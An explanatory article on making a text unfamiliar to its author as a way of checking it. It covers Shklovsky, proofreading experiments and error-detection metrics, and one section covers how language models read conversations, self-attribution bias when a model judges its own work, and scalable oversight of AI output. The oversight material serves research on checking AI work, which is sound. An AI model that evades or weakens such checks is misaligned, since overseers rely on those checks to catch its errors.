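# Defamiliarizing a text so that its own author can check it

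## What does it mean to make a text unfamiliar to its own author?

Defamiliarizing a text means changing how it appears, but not what it claims, so that its author, or a reader who already has expectations about it, checks it afresh. Each specific way of doing this is a transformation. Many writers do this informally. They read a draft aloud, print it in another typeface, or go through it from the last sentence to the first, because they think they may miss errors of their own that another reader would catch. People who use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do something similar when they paste a model's answer into a new chat and ask for a critique.

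### Origins of the idea

"Defamiliarization" is one of several English translations of *ostranenie*, "making strange", a term from literary theory that the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky coined in his essay "Art as Device" (1917). The essay appears in English in *Viktor Shklovsky* (2017), a selection that Alexandra Berlina edited and translated.

Shklovsky begins with habit, which he says makes routine actions unconscious. His essay quotes a diary entry in which Tolstoy, while dusting a room, came to the sofa and could not remember whether he had already dusted it. Shklovsky argues that habit affects language too. In everyday speech, people register the first sounds of a word and supply the rest, so they recognize the word without properly hearing it. For Shklovsky, art exists to make people see things again, and it does so by making perception slower and more difficult.

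One of the essay's examples is closely relevant to checking texts. In an article against flogging, Tolstoy described the punishment literally, as stripping people, throwing them on the floor and beating them with sticks, and then asked why the authorities did not prick them with needles instead. Shklovsky observed that this proposal would change the form of the act "without changing its essence". Tolstoy's purpose was moral, but a proofreader who changes the form of a page also needs its content to stay the same.

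Berlina (2020) argues in *Ostranenie* that the term should name an effect on the reader rather than a device in the text, because the device is only a precondition for the effect and may fail to produce it. Similarly, in proofreading, experiments are needed to test whether reversing a page makes it unfamiliar to its author. The effect may also fade with repetition. Shklovsky described how vivid phrases become stock ones through use, and an editor who reads every draft backwards could presumably get used to that too.

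The practical advice is about four centuries older. In *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, Leonardo tells painters that people recognize errors better in others' work than in their own. He advises them to keep a flat mirror and often look at their picture in it, because the reversed image will seem like another painter's work and they can judge its faults better. He also recommends taking breaks, and stepping back to see more of the picture at a glance. In a nearby note, he tells painters to listen patiently to everyone's opinion.

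Of these remedies, only the mirror and the step back are defamiliarization as defined above, because they change how the picture looks. A break changes the painter's state of mind, and an outside opinion brings in another judge. The mirror is convenient because a crooked shoulder in the painting is still crooked in the reflection.

### What a transformation changes and what it must keep

A checker can make a text unfamiliar by changing its order, wording, surrounding context, stated author or medium. Each change is useful only if the error survives it. Otherwise, the checker is examining a cleaner text than the one that needs correcting. The table gives an example of each change and a way it can remove an error.

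| What changes | Example | How the error can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Reading the sentences or the steps of a proof from last to first | "This" and "therefore" no longer point to the right thing, so a faulty inference disappears |
| Wording | Paraphrase, or translation into another language | Whoever rewords the text corrects the error without noticing |
| Surrounding context | Showing one paragraph alone, or a model's answer without the conversation that led to it | The passage that the error contradicts is missing |
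| Stated author | Removing the name, or presenting the draft as a colleague's | It stays, because the text is the same |
| Medium | Printing the text, changing the typeface, reading aloud | A spelling mistake such as "there" for "their" is inaudible |

Rewording probably needs the most care. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrasing as restating a text in different words while retaining the original meaning. By that definition, a faithful paraphrase of a false sentence is also false. In practice, a fluent writer or model may turn a nonsensical sentence into a sensible one, or introduce a new mistake. A checker who finds something wrong in a reworded copy therefore has to check whether it is also in the original.

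Defamiliarization is easy to confuse with three other ways of checking a text. The first is to ask a second reader, who sees the same page but may know things that the author does not. The second is to produce a new answer, for instance by solving the problem again, and compare the results. The third is to run a test that brings in evidence from outside the text, as when a programmer executes the code or a researcher counts the patients in the trial's register. Transforming the text supplies no new knowledge or evidence. At most it helps checkers use what they already know, so an author who sincerely believes something false will probably still believe it after changing the typeface. The methods are also easy to combine, which matters when interpreting experiments. Someone who pastes a model's answer into a new chat with a different model has changed both the context and the reader, and cannot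 tell which change helped.

### One error under three transformations

The sentence "The trial enrolled 240 patients, 120 in each of three groups" contains a local error, meaning one visible within a single word, sentence or step. Three groups of 120 make 360, so at least one number is wrong.

Reversing the sentence word by word gives "groups three of each in 120 patients 240 enrolled trial The". All three numbers are still there, but the grammar that related them is gone, and "120" now stands next to "patients" as if it were the total. A proofreader reading this way might well notice a misspelling such as "pateints", but the arithmetic error is much harder to notice because the string no longer makes a claim that could be false.

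If the proofreader reverses the order of the sentences but leaves each one intact, the error remains and only the text before it changes. Someone reading backwards has not just read an introduction that announced a trial of 240 people in three equal groups, and so may be less ready to accept the sentence without checking it. Isolation goes further and removes the neighbouring sentences altogether. The proofreader can still catch this error, because the sentence contains everything needed to check it.

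Now suppose the methods section contains "The trial enrolled 240 patients" and the results section, two pages later, contains "Each of the three groups had 120 patients." The contradiction is the same, but it is now a relational error, meaning one that a reader can see only by comparing two or more parts of the text. Word-by-word reversal is as unhelpful as before. Sentence-by-sentence reversal keeps both statements, but they are still two pages apart, and the reader must now remember the group sizes until they reach the total. Isolation, which worked best for the local version, makes the relational one impossible to find, because each sentence is plausible on its own.

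A different rearrangement, copying every statement about patient numbers into one list, would put the two sentences side by side and in effect turn the relational error into a local one. But whoever makes the list has to guess in advance which statements belong together. Even if the comparison succeeds, the text alone can't show whether the trial had 360 patients, groups of 80, or only two groups, so someone has to consult the trial's records.

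### Measuring whether a check has worked

Experiments on checking usually plant a known number of errors in a text and count what the checker reports. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of the errors present that the checker finds. Precision is the share of the checker's reported errors that are real. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

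The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a report has 100 sentences, and 10 of them contain one error each. An editor reading it in the ordinary way flags 8 sentences, 6 of which contain errors. That leaves 4 errors in the 92 unflagged sentences, or one in every 23. If the editor then flags 23 of those sentences at random, on average one of them will contain an error.

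| Reading | Sentences flagged | Real errors among them | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 6 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary, plus 23 random flags | 31 | 7 | 70% | 23% | 0.34 |
| Genuinely better | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

In the middle row, the detection rate rises by ten percentage points although the editor has learned nothing about the text. A transformation can easily have this effect, because an odd-looking page, or an instruction to treat the draft as a stranger's, may just make people more suspicious, so that they flag more of everything. A higher detection rate is evidence of better reading only if false alarms have not increased too, so careful experimenters report both and include some texts with no errors.

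F1 can also be the wrong summary, because it gives precision and detection equal weight. A hospital checking drug doses would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed overdose.

### How a language model reads a conversation

A language model receives text in the form of a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role. A user message, or user turn, holds what a person typed or material that someone wants the model to work on. An assistant turn normally holds what the model produced earlier. Software converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates its reply one token at a time, based on the whole sequence. There is a fixed limit on how many tokens the model can take in at once, usually called the context window.

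A model's earlier reasoning influences a review only if it is in the input, so a user can exclude it by opening a fresh context, a new session that contains the work but not the conversation that produced it. A human author can get the same effect only by forgetting. The application, not the model, also assigns the user and assistant roles. OpenAI notes that developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. An experimenter can therefore change a program's apparent author without changing its text, by placing it in either a user turn or an assistant turn.

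*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution implicit when the structure of the conversation suggests who wrote the work, and explicit when the prompt states the author outright, for example with "you wrote this". The paper also distinguishes the apparent author from the real one. In on-policy evaluation, the model judges something it has just produced in the current interaction. In off-policy evaluation, it judges fixed material supplied from elsewhere, even if that material sits in an assistant turn. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Off-policy tests are convenient for researchers because every model sees the same examples, but a coding assistant that reviews its own new code is working on-policy.

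### Scalable oversight

Checking AI output is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) framed the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

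The first definition is about scarce attention and the second about difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code is too difficult for experts to understand. With that much code, the slow, deliberate reading that Shklovsky wanted from art would take people a lot of time.

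People most want AI for difficult tasks where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to obtain, but they need that same judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, calls this a "dependency trap". Developers already use models for part of the checking, and sometimes a model checks its own work, like an author rereading a draft.

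## Are authors worse than other readers at finding their own errors?

Many writers assume that authors are worse at finding their own errors, and a 1993 experiment supports this. Students in it caught fewer errors in essays they had just written than in other students' essays. Later researchers have struggled to replicate the difference, and some of their results suggest that authors do better. The usual explanation, that readers see what they expect to see, has better support than the claim about authors.

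### How expectation can hide an error

Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, describes how the psychologists Daneman and Stainton explained their 1993 results. Authors remember their text in detail. When they reread it, an occasional word is enough to remind them of the rest of the sentence, so they look closely at fewer words and fill in the others from memory. If a word on the page differs from the one they remember, they may skip it or look at it without noticing the difference.

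Psychologists call this top-down reading because the reader's knowledge guides it, whereas details on the page guide bottom-up reading. Eye movements should show which kind is happening. A reader's eyes jump about eight letters at a time and rest for a little under a quarter of a second between jumps. During each rest, called a fixation, the reader sees only the words near the centre of gaze sharply. Someone who relies on memory should make fewer fixations and longer jumps.

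In 1967 the education researcher Kenneth Goodman claimed that all skilled reading is a "guessing game" in which people use as few visual cues as they can. One of his examples was a proficient adult who repeatedly rereads his own paper and misses the same misprints each time. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review half a century of later research and conclude that Goodman was mostly wrong. Skilled readers look directly at most of the words on a page. They skip predictable words more often than others, but only when they can already see the expected word at the edge of their vision. They are unlikely to skip a different word in its place.

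Readers nevertheless miss errors they have looked at. In an experiment from Staub's laboratory, students read single sentences, some of which repeated "the", left out "the" or repeated a noun. After each of these sentences, they said whether anything had been wrong with it. Huang and Staub later used a similar design with pairs of swapped words.

| Error | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 46% |
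| Omitted "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67% |
| Swapped words | "The boy on sat the school bus" | 86% |
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | 90% |

Even students who looked directly at both copies of "the" missed the repetition about a third of the time. When they missed it, their eyes moved as they did over a correct sentence, without extra pauses or backtracking. Children aged seven and eight, who read slowly and often looked directly at both copies, noticed only 18% of the repetitions, about the rate at which they reported errors in correct sentences.

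### Inference from what the reader expects

Huang and Staub favour an explanation called rational inference, or the noisy-channel account, which Gibson and colleagues developed. It treats what the reader sees as imperfect evidence of what the writer intended, since writers make slips and eyes make mistakes. In the notation of probability,

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

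The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given what the reader perceived. It depends on how likely that sentence was beforehand and how easily a slip could have turned it into what the reader perceived. People readily supply the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter", because writers often drop a small word. They are much less willing to delete the "to" from "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers seldom add one by accident.

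The same reasoning suggests why an author might be at a disadvantage. Suppose an author types "The drug is now safe for children" but meant to type "not" instead of "now". Suppose also that a reader's eyes mistake "not" for "now" once in 50 times but always see "now" correctly. A stranger who considers the two words equally likely sees "now" and concludes, at odds of 50 to 1, that the printed word is "now". The author remembers writing "not" and might start with odds of 200 to 1 in favour of it. Seeing "now" reduces those odds to 4 to 1, so the author still believes that the printed word is "not". The stranger has read the word correctly but may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Only the author knows what the sentence was supposed to say, which helps if the author notices the word.

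If this account is right, readers' eyes should hesitate as they perceive an error and then correct it, but Huang and Staub found no sign of hesitation. They suggest that readers sometimes hold two words in mind before fitting either into the sentence, and settle on the sensible order before the error disrupts their reading. That would explain the lack of hesitation, but it remains a proposal. Under a rival theory, readers recognize several words at once and lose track of their order. This explains well why they miss swapped words, but Huang and Staub point out that it can't easily explain why people miss a repeated "the" so much more often than a repeated noun, or why they miss an omission at all.

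Readers also have expectations about errors. Gibson and colleagues found that people "corrected" implausible sentences less often when the experiment contained many of them. A proofreader who knows that a page has mistakes may therefore read it differently from an author who believes the draft is clean.

### What people do when they proofread

*Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014) compared ordinary reading with proofreading in two experiments of 48 people each. Participants first read sentences for comprehension and then checked a second set for errors. They had not written any of the sentences themselves. The errors were misspellings that made non-words in one experiment, such as "trcak" for "track", and real but wrong words in the other, such as "trial" for "trail".

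People found 89% of the misspellings and 81% of the wrong words, with few false alarms for both. When checking for wrong words, they looked directly at uncommon words 93% of the time, compared with 85% in ordinary reading, and their first look at such a word lasted 312 milliseconds on average, up from 248. Proofreaders who know what they are looking for can therefore counteract some of the tendency to skim.

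The kind of error readers were looking for also changed how they used context. In ordinary reading, they spent slightly longer on a surprising word than on a predictable one. Looking for misspellings did not reliably change that difference, presumably because readers can see that "trcak" is not a word without any context. When they looked for wrong words, the difference in total viewing time grew from 21 to 75 milliseconds. They had to use their expectations, since "trial" is an error only if the writer meant "trail". A method that stopped readers from predicting anything would therefore make some errors harder to find.

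Proofreaders also miss more misspellings in function words, the small grammatical words such as "of" and "the", than in content words such as nouns and verbs, as Saint-Aubin, Losier and colleagues note in *Are Letter Detection and Proofreading Tasks Equivalent?*. In Burgoyne's second experiment, described below, participants found 82% of function-word errors and 91% of content-word errors. Function words are usually shorter, and readers tend to skip short words, but length can't be the whole explanation. Huang and Staub cite an experiment in which people reading aloud failed to say both copies of a repeated "the" more than 30% of the time. With a repeated "one", which is just as short, they failed less than 5% of the time.

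Finding one error can also make the next one easier to miss. When researchers tracked people's eyes as they looked for typos in lists of words, those who had detected a first typo were more likely to miss a second. They searched faster after the first and looked at the second more briefly, as if partly satisfied with the first find. Radiologists have the same problem when reading X-rays. Because the typo study used lists of words rather than sentences, grammar and meaning had little chance to create expectations, so this seems to be a separate cause of missed errors that would affect a stranger as well as an author.

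### Familiarity with someone else's text

Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that reading a text beforehand made people better at proofreading it. Some participants read error-free versions of short passages several times before they proofread versions with typos. They detected about 10% more of the typos than people who had not seen the passages before. This means expectation alone doesn't decide how well people proofread, because it should have made the participants who knew the passages worse.

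Levy and Begin (1984), in a follow-up also called *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in the original design and found that people proofread familiar passages faster and more accurately. They attributed this to attention, since someone who already understands a passage can focus less on its meaning and more on its spelling.

The errors in Levy's original study were non-words such as "ahout" for "about", which readers could have found by scanning for odd combinations of letters while hardly reading at all. Burgoyne describes a later experiment in which Levy and other colleagues tested this by planting real words in the wrong places, such as "sail" for "sale". Familiarity helped people find those too, so they must have been following the meaning. They may also have noticed that the sentence no longer matched the one they had read before.

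That second possibility limits what the result implies for authors. Levy's readers had seen a correct version, so any mismatch between their memory and the page signaled an error. An author's memory works as well only if what the author had in mind was correct. How people become familiar with a text may matter too. In another set of experiments, people who copied out a passage on a keyboard later proofread it faster and more accurately, while people who wrote an essay from the passage's information proofread it faster but not more accurately. Composing seems to have removed the gain in accuracy, although neither group was checking an essay of its own.

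### Experiments with authors

Daneman and Stainton had students write about student life for 30 minutes. Twenty minutes later, the students proofread either their own essay, another student's essay that they had not seen before, or another student's essay after reading a clean copy of it. The researchers had added errors to every essay, such as "student like" for "student life", and told the students so.

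Students who proofread their own essays detected 20% fewer errors than students who proofread someone else's essay after reading a clean copy of it. They also did worse than students who proofread an unfamiliar essay. As in Levy's work, familiarity with another person's essay helped, here by 7%. In a second experiment, students waited two weeks before proofreading and then checked their own essays as accurately as a familiar essay by someone else.

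Daneman and Stainton concluded that the problem was extreme familiarity, not authorship itself. On this view, some familiarity frees attention, but too much makes readers rely on memory. This reasonably reconciles their results with Levy's and suggests an easy remedy, which is to wait. But each condition had only about ten students. With groups that small, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Small studies that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it. They are also poor evidence that a difference has disappeared, so the recovery after two weeks is as uncertain as the original deficit.

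Later work on collaborative writing found the opposite. A computer program replaced function words with other real words in passages that participants had written and in passages by other people. The results supported the idea that the changes stand out to authors against wording they know, rather than the idea that authors overlook them because they can predict their own text so well. The researchers also concluded that altering the typescript so much that writers no longer recognize their text could make other people's errors in it less noticeable, which is a problem for defamiliarization.

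Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012), in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, also found an advantage for authors, though in searching for a letter rather than finding errors. They asked 36 people to search for a particular letter while reading an essay of their own and one by another participant. People missed the letter less often in their own essays, which counts against the idea that authors barely look at the words they have written.

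### Burgoyne's larger test

Burgoyne tested 163 students in two eye-tracking experiments. The students wrote essays of about 500 words, and Burgoyne then planted 20 errors in each, some misspellings and some wrong words. The first experiment closely followed Daneman and Stainton's, but the difference was in the opposite direction. Students found 88.6% of the errors in their own essays and 83.3% of those in other students' essays. This difference was not significant at the usual 5% threshold, because one at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if authorship had no effect (p = .059).

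One possible defence of the 1993 finding was that these students were familiar with their essays but not overfamiliar. But a theory in which familiarity first helps and then harms can fit either outcome unless someone measures or controls the familiarity. In the second experiment, Burgoyne tried to control it by dividing 100 students into four equal groups, which proofread either their own essay or another student's, with or without time to memorize it first.

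In the memorizing groups, students who had studied their own essays found fewer errors than those who had studied somebody else's, as predicted. The difference was a little over half a standard deviation and narrowly missed significance (p = .051). It was clearer in function words, where the authors found 78% of the errors and the other students 86%, but was not significant there either (p = .060). The authors also made significantly fewer fixations on average (707 against 857) and finished significantly sooner (163 seconds against 197), as one would expect if they were relying on memory.

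This is the best evidence that the proposed mechanism operates in authors, but it has a gap. Authors who had memorized their essays did not differ significantly in their eye movements from authors who hadn't. The two groups also scored almost the same, 9.76 and 9.63, on a memory test given to check whether the studying had worked. Both scores were close to the maximum, so the test could not show whether memorizing had made anyone more familiar with an essay they had just written. Among students who had not studied, authors found slightly more errors in content words and slightly fewer in function words than other readers did, but neither difference was significant.

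Burgoyne then pooled four comparisons from the two experiments, one of them from a session a week after the students had written their essays. On average, authors did worse by 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. If the true effect were 0.11, a researcher would need about 4,298 people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The interval may not be quite right, because the calculation treated the comparisons as independent although some students took part in two of them. A moderate disadvantage is still possible, but the data give no good reason to believe in one as large as Daneman and Stainton reported.

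High scores also made differences hard to detect. A student who finds 88.6% of 20 errors misses only two or three, and the gap between the two conditions in the first experiment was about one error per essay. Readers would miss more errors in a longer or more difficult text, which would make any effect of authorship easier to detect.

Differences between individual students were easier to detect. Those who did well in one session of the first experiment tended to do well in the next, and those who scored higher on tests of abstract problem solving found more errors. Reading comprehension scores did not reliably predict success. Students who made more fixations also tended to find more errors, although this doesn't prove that making someone look at more words would help them.

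### Planted typos and an author's real mistakes

All these experiments on error detection used planted errors, which the author had not made. An author who wrote "life" and now sees "like" can notice that the word has changed. But an author who typed "like" by mistake and has reread the sentence several times since may remember it with the mistake in it. Burgoyne compares planted errors to the unwanted changes that a well-meaning copy editor sometimes makes. Finding such changes is a useful skill, but experiments that test it may make authors look better than they are at finding their own errors.

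Burgoyne also excluded swaps such as "their" for "there", because many students confuse those words and might not have recognized the error. This was sensible for an experiment on attention, but authors outside the laboratory do confuse such words, and a reader who knows the difference is more likely to catch the mistake.

Errors of reasoning are even less like a planted typo. Suppose an author concludes that a drug cured patients who would have recovered anyway. Every word may be the one the author intended, so comparing the page with memory reveals no mismatch. To find the error, the author has to doubt the inference, which depends more on how people judge their own arguments than on how they read. A two-week break could help an author see a dropped "the", but Daneman and Stainton's experiment offers no evidence that it would help the author see the mistaken conclusion about the drug.

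## Which ways of changing the page help human proofreaders?

Reading aloud has the best experimental support of the changes that writing guides usually recommend. Hard-to-read typefaces don't seem to help, printing a text makes no consistent difference to accuracy, and there is hardly any direct evidence about reading backward. In nearly all the experiments, people proofread texts that someone else had written, so the results can show whether a technique improves proofreading in general, but not whether it works by making an author's own draft unfamiliar.

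### Reading backward

University advice on proofreading often includes reading backward. The CUNY Graduate Center Writing Center tells students to read from the last sentence to the first, so that they read more slowly and concentrate on grammar instead of content. The University of Edinburgh's *Proofreading tips* (2025) also recommends going backward one sentence at a time, and Grand Valley State University suggests going by sentence or by paragraph. All three keep the normal word order within each sentence.

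No accessible experiment shows whether reading backward helps proofreaders. Riefer apparently tested it in the early 1990s, but the results are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people search scrambled text for a particular letter.

Schindler (1978), in *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters*, gave 200 students ten 60-word passages and a minute per passage to circle every instance of a letter. Five passages were ordinary prose. In the other five, Schindler had rearranged the surrounding words so that they made no sense. The table shows how often students missed the letter, counting only its first appearance in a word.

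| Where the letter was | Missed in prose | Missed in scrambled text |
|---|---|---|
| Function words, such as "of" | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| Content words, such as nouns | 2.8% | 3.4% |

Scrambling helped people find letters in function words and made them slightly worse at finding letters in content words. Both effects were statistically significant, but the difference across all the letters was not. Even in the scrambled text, students missed letters in function words more than three times as often as in content words, so the surrounding sentence can't be the main reason people overlook small words. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) describe earlier experiments by Healy and colleagues with a similar result for "the".

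Schindler also told half the students to ignore the meaning and search each word letter by letter. These students missed as many letters as those who simply read the passages. Deciding to look only at the letters may therefore have little effect on how someone reads.

These students were searching correctly spelled words, which is different from noticing a mistake. If the pattern carries over to proofreading, someone who reads word by word from the end might catch slightly more errors in words such as "of" and slightly fewer in nouns and verbs. They would also need more time, since two earlier experiments Schindler describes found that people search scrambled text more slowly than prose.

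Word-by-word reversal also limits which errors a reader can find. Misspellings that make non-words still stand out, and a repeated "the" may be easier to notice because the two copies stay side by side while the phrase around them stops making sense. But a missing word leaves no gap, a wrong word looks fine on its own, and two swapped words can't stand out when every word is out of order.

Some Torah scribes read backward, which suits their task much better than it suits proofreading a new report. HaSoferet's *Proofreading, part 15*, a scribe's account of the work, describes one person reading the letters from a model text one at a time while another checks them off in the new scroll. Some people do this from the end so that they can't anticipate the next letter. They can catch a wrong or missing word without understanding the sentence because they are comparing the scroll with a correct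 copy, which someone proofreading a new report doesn't have.

Reading the sentences in reverse order leaves the grammar of each one intact, so a reader can still find missing words, wrong words and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. However, it may do less than its supporters hope to stop authors anticipating what comes next within a sentence. If an occasional word is enough to remind authors of a whole sentence, as Daneman and Stainton proposed, its first few words will do so whichever order the sentences are read in. Reversal also makes missing steps, contradictions and abrupt changes of topic harder to notice.

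Writing centres recommend the technique because it takes attention away from content, but this is likely to help most with the errors people already find easiest. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reviews earlier experiments in which people found spelling mistakes more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, which they can detect only by relating several words or sentences. It explains that spelling mistakes take little attention to find, while the other errors take a lot.

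### Reading aloud and listening

Cushing and Bodner (2022) compared reading aloud with reading silently and with reading in Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to be hard to read. Nebel, in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, describes the second of their two experiments, in which each participant proofread passages in all three ways. Each passage contained between one and five errors of grammar or word choice, of the sort that spelling and grammar checkers often miss. Participants did far better when they read aloud than in either other condition. Sans Forgetica did not improve their proofreading.

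Because everyone used all three methods, differences in skill between participants can't explain the result. Enthusiasm for reading aloud can't explain it either, because participants rated it no higher than silent reading beforehand. Surprisingly, they still rated the two equally afterwards, despite doing so much better when they read aloud. But Nebel does not report false alarms, so a greater readiness to mark things as errors could account for some of the gain.

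The most obvious possible reason that reading aloud helps is that people have to identify a word before they can say it, so they are less able to fill it in from memory. Reading aloud doesn't catch every error, though, since people often say a repeated "the" only once.

People may also hear mistakes they would not see. UNC Writing Center's *Reading Aloud* suggests that a sentence with a missing word or a copying mistake is very likely to sound wrong. But silent readers may already get some of this benefit. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reports three experiments, the first with 80 students, on misspellings in stressed and unstressed syllables. When people were reading for meaning, they found misspellings more reliably in stressed syllables, which suggests that they were sounding out the words in their heads.

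Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues (2013), in *Thinking one thing, saying another*, found that people reported more mind-wandering when they read aloud than when they read silently. Their intonation was almost normal while their minds wandered, and they understood the passage about equally well whether they read it aloud or silently.

In *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*, Roberts, Hu and colleagues (2023) had students read short passages aloud or silently and then answer multiple-choice questions. In the first experiment, 47 students answered 80% of the questions correctly after reading aloud and 72% after reading silently. Over four experiments, reading aloud consistently helped only with questions about details stated in the passage, not with questions about its theme or what one could infer from it. If proofreading is similar, reading aloud should help people notice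 the exact words on the page more than it helps them notice a bad argument, but that is an extrapolation from memory tests.

The simplest explanation for why reading aloud helps is that it often takes longer than reading silently. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, an article on Burgoyne's eye-tracking experiments, reports that students who spent longer proofreading found more errors. This is only a correlation, since careful people may both take longer and find more. Researchers could test the explanation by requiring silent readers to spend as much time on a text as people need to read it aloud. Until someone does, it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from speaking.

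Oregon State University recommends having a computer read the text aloud while the author follows along, because errors that an author mentally corrects will often stand out. An author reading aloud may say the word they meant to write, and software avoids this by pronouncing the word on the page. But an author who is following along no longer has to identify each word, and may stop listening. Cushing and Bodner studied people using their own voices, so their result doesn't show whether listening works as well.

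### Harder typefaces

Psychologists call text disfluent when it takes effort to read. According to the disfluency hypothesis, this effort makes people think more carefully. In Discover's *How Fonts Affect Learning and Memory*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer says that a difficult font makes readers focus on the material instead of skimming it. *Why are Background Telephone Conversations Distracting?* (Marsh, Ljung and colleagues, 2018) describes a common version of the theory, in which a difficult font signals that the task is hard, so people concentrate more to keep up their performance.

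In several early experiments, researchers blurred words or used faint or handwriting-like type, and reported gains in memory or reasoning of about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. In 2018, a team at RMIT University in Australia released Sans Forgetica, a font it said would improve memory. The British Psychological Society describes the reasoning as "desirable difficulty", the idea that people remember things better when learning them takes some effort.

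Later results were disappointing. *Reading Information in “Sans Forgetica” Does Not Help People to Learn* (Hall, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments in which people found the font harder to read than Arial but remembered no more. Nebel also cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Xie, Zhou and Liu, which found that hard-to-read text had little or no benefit for learning. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a study by Cui, Harrison and Liu in which Sans Forgetica did not raise scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. This result is particularly relevant to checking because people solve these puzzles by questioning an answer that seems right.

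Experiments on finding errors are no more encouraging. In *The impact of font on typo detection*, people searched for typos in Arial and in a narrow, high-contrast font. The harder font slowed them down without changing their overall accuracy, and it made them worse at noticing swapped letters. This suggests that slowing down isn't enough to improve proofreading, although the harder font also made the letters less clear, which may have offset any benefit of reading more slowly.

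This could also be why reading aloud works where a hard-to-read font does not. The font makes people spend extra effort identifying letters, which does little to help them notice a correctly spelled but wrong word. Reading aloud keeps the letters clear and makes people say each word. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly.

A hard-to-read font may help proofreaders in a noisy room. In *Effects of speech on proofreading*, Halin, Marsh and colleagues (2014) had Swedish students look for errors in texts of about 1,020 words, either in silence or with irrelevant speech in the background. According to a review by Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), *What impacts success in proofreading?*, the speech made the students worse at finding errors of meaning in Times New Roman but not in Haettenschweiler, a heavy, condensed font. But the students found spelling errors harder to detect in Haettenschweiler.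 Marsh and colleagues found a similar benefit in an office task, where hearing half of a telephone conversation distracted people more than hearing both halves, but not when the font was hard to read. Someone who can work somewhere quiet would do better to move there and keep the readable font.

Most of the evidence that Mouthaan and Vitello review favours making text easier to read. In one experiment, 165 German speakers had 50 seconds to check each of 40 texts. They found more errors as the type grew from 8 to 14 points, and more with dark letters on a light background than the reverse. They also read more words in larger type, so they may have found more errors partly because they got further through each text before time ran out. In another experiment, people found more errors with one-and-a-half or double line spacing than with single spacing.

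Edinburgh, however, only advises trying a *different* typeface. Changing a draft from Arial to Times New Roman makes it look new without making it hard to read, and none of these experiments tested that. Letter-search experiments give a slight hint that it might help. Koriat and colleagues note that people missed fewer letters in "the" when experimenters altered the mix of capitals and small letters, perhaps because the word no longer had its usual shape. But those people were searching a text they had not written.

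### Printing the text

*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022), a companion review with the same main title, covers 26 experiments that compared proofreading on paper and on screen. Twenty-five of them measured accuracy.

| Result for accuracy | Number of experiments |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | 15 |
| Paper better | 5 |
| Paper better in some comparisons only | 4 |
| Screen better in some comparisons only | 1 |

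Nine experiments favoured paper at least partly, and only one favoured screens, which it did in comparisons that involved poor-quality print. That split is more lopsided than expected by chance, so paper may have had a real advantage under some conditions. But researchers ran 19 of the 26 experiments before 2000, often with people who had little experience of computers. Early screens had coarse, jagged letters, and people usually read more slowly on them than on paper. No experiment since 2000 has found that screens slow people down.

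The four largest of the seven newer experiments, by Köpper and colleagues, found no significant difference in accuracy between paper and screen. The other three favoured paper at least partly, but two of them have obvious problems. In one, participants marked errors by hand on paper and with tracked changes on screen, so the correction method differed as well as the medium. In the other, participants used a tablet that some of them found awkward to touch.

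In the tablet study, participants pointed at the text and ran a finger or pen along it more often on paper, and those who did this more tended to find more errors. Writers could try this when proofreading on paper. The touching may have kept participants' eyes moving word by word, or more careful readers may be more likely to use a finger. An experimenter could test whether touching helps by telling half the participants to do it.

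People in these experiments checked newspaper articles, textbook passages and short stories. A writer who prints a draft after a week of looking at it on a screen is in a different situation, because the paper version looks new. The experiments show that paper has no dependable advantage as a medium, but they don't show whether the switch itself helps.

### Waiting before checking

Waiting before proofreading lets the author's memory of the text fade without changing the page. The main evidence that this helps is Daneman and Stainton's small experiment, in which authors no longer did worse at proofreading their own essays after two weeks. The experiment can't show whether one night would be enough or a month would be better.

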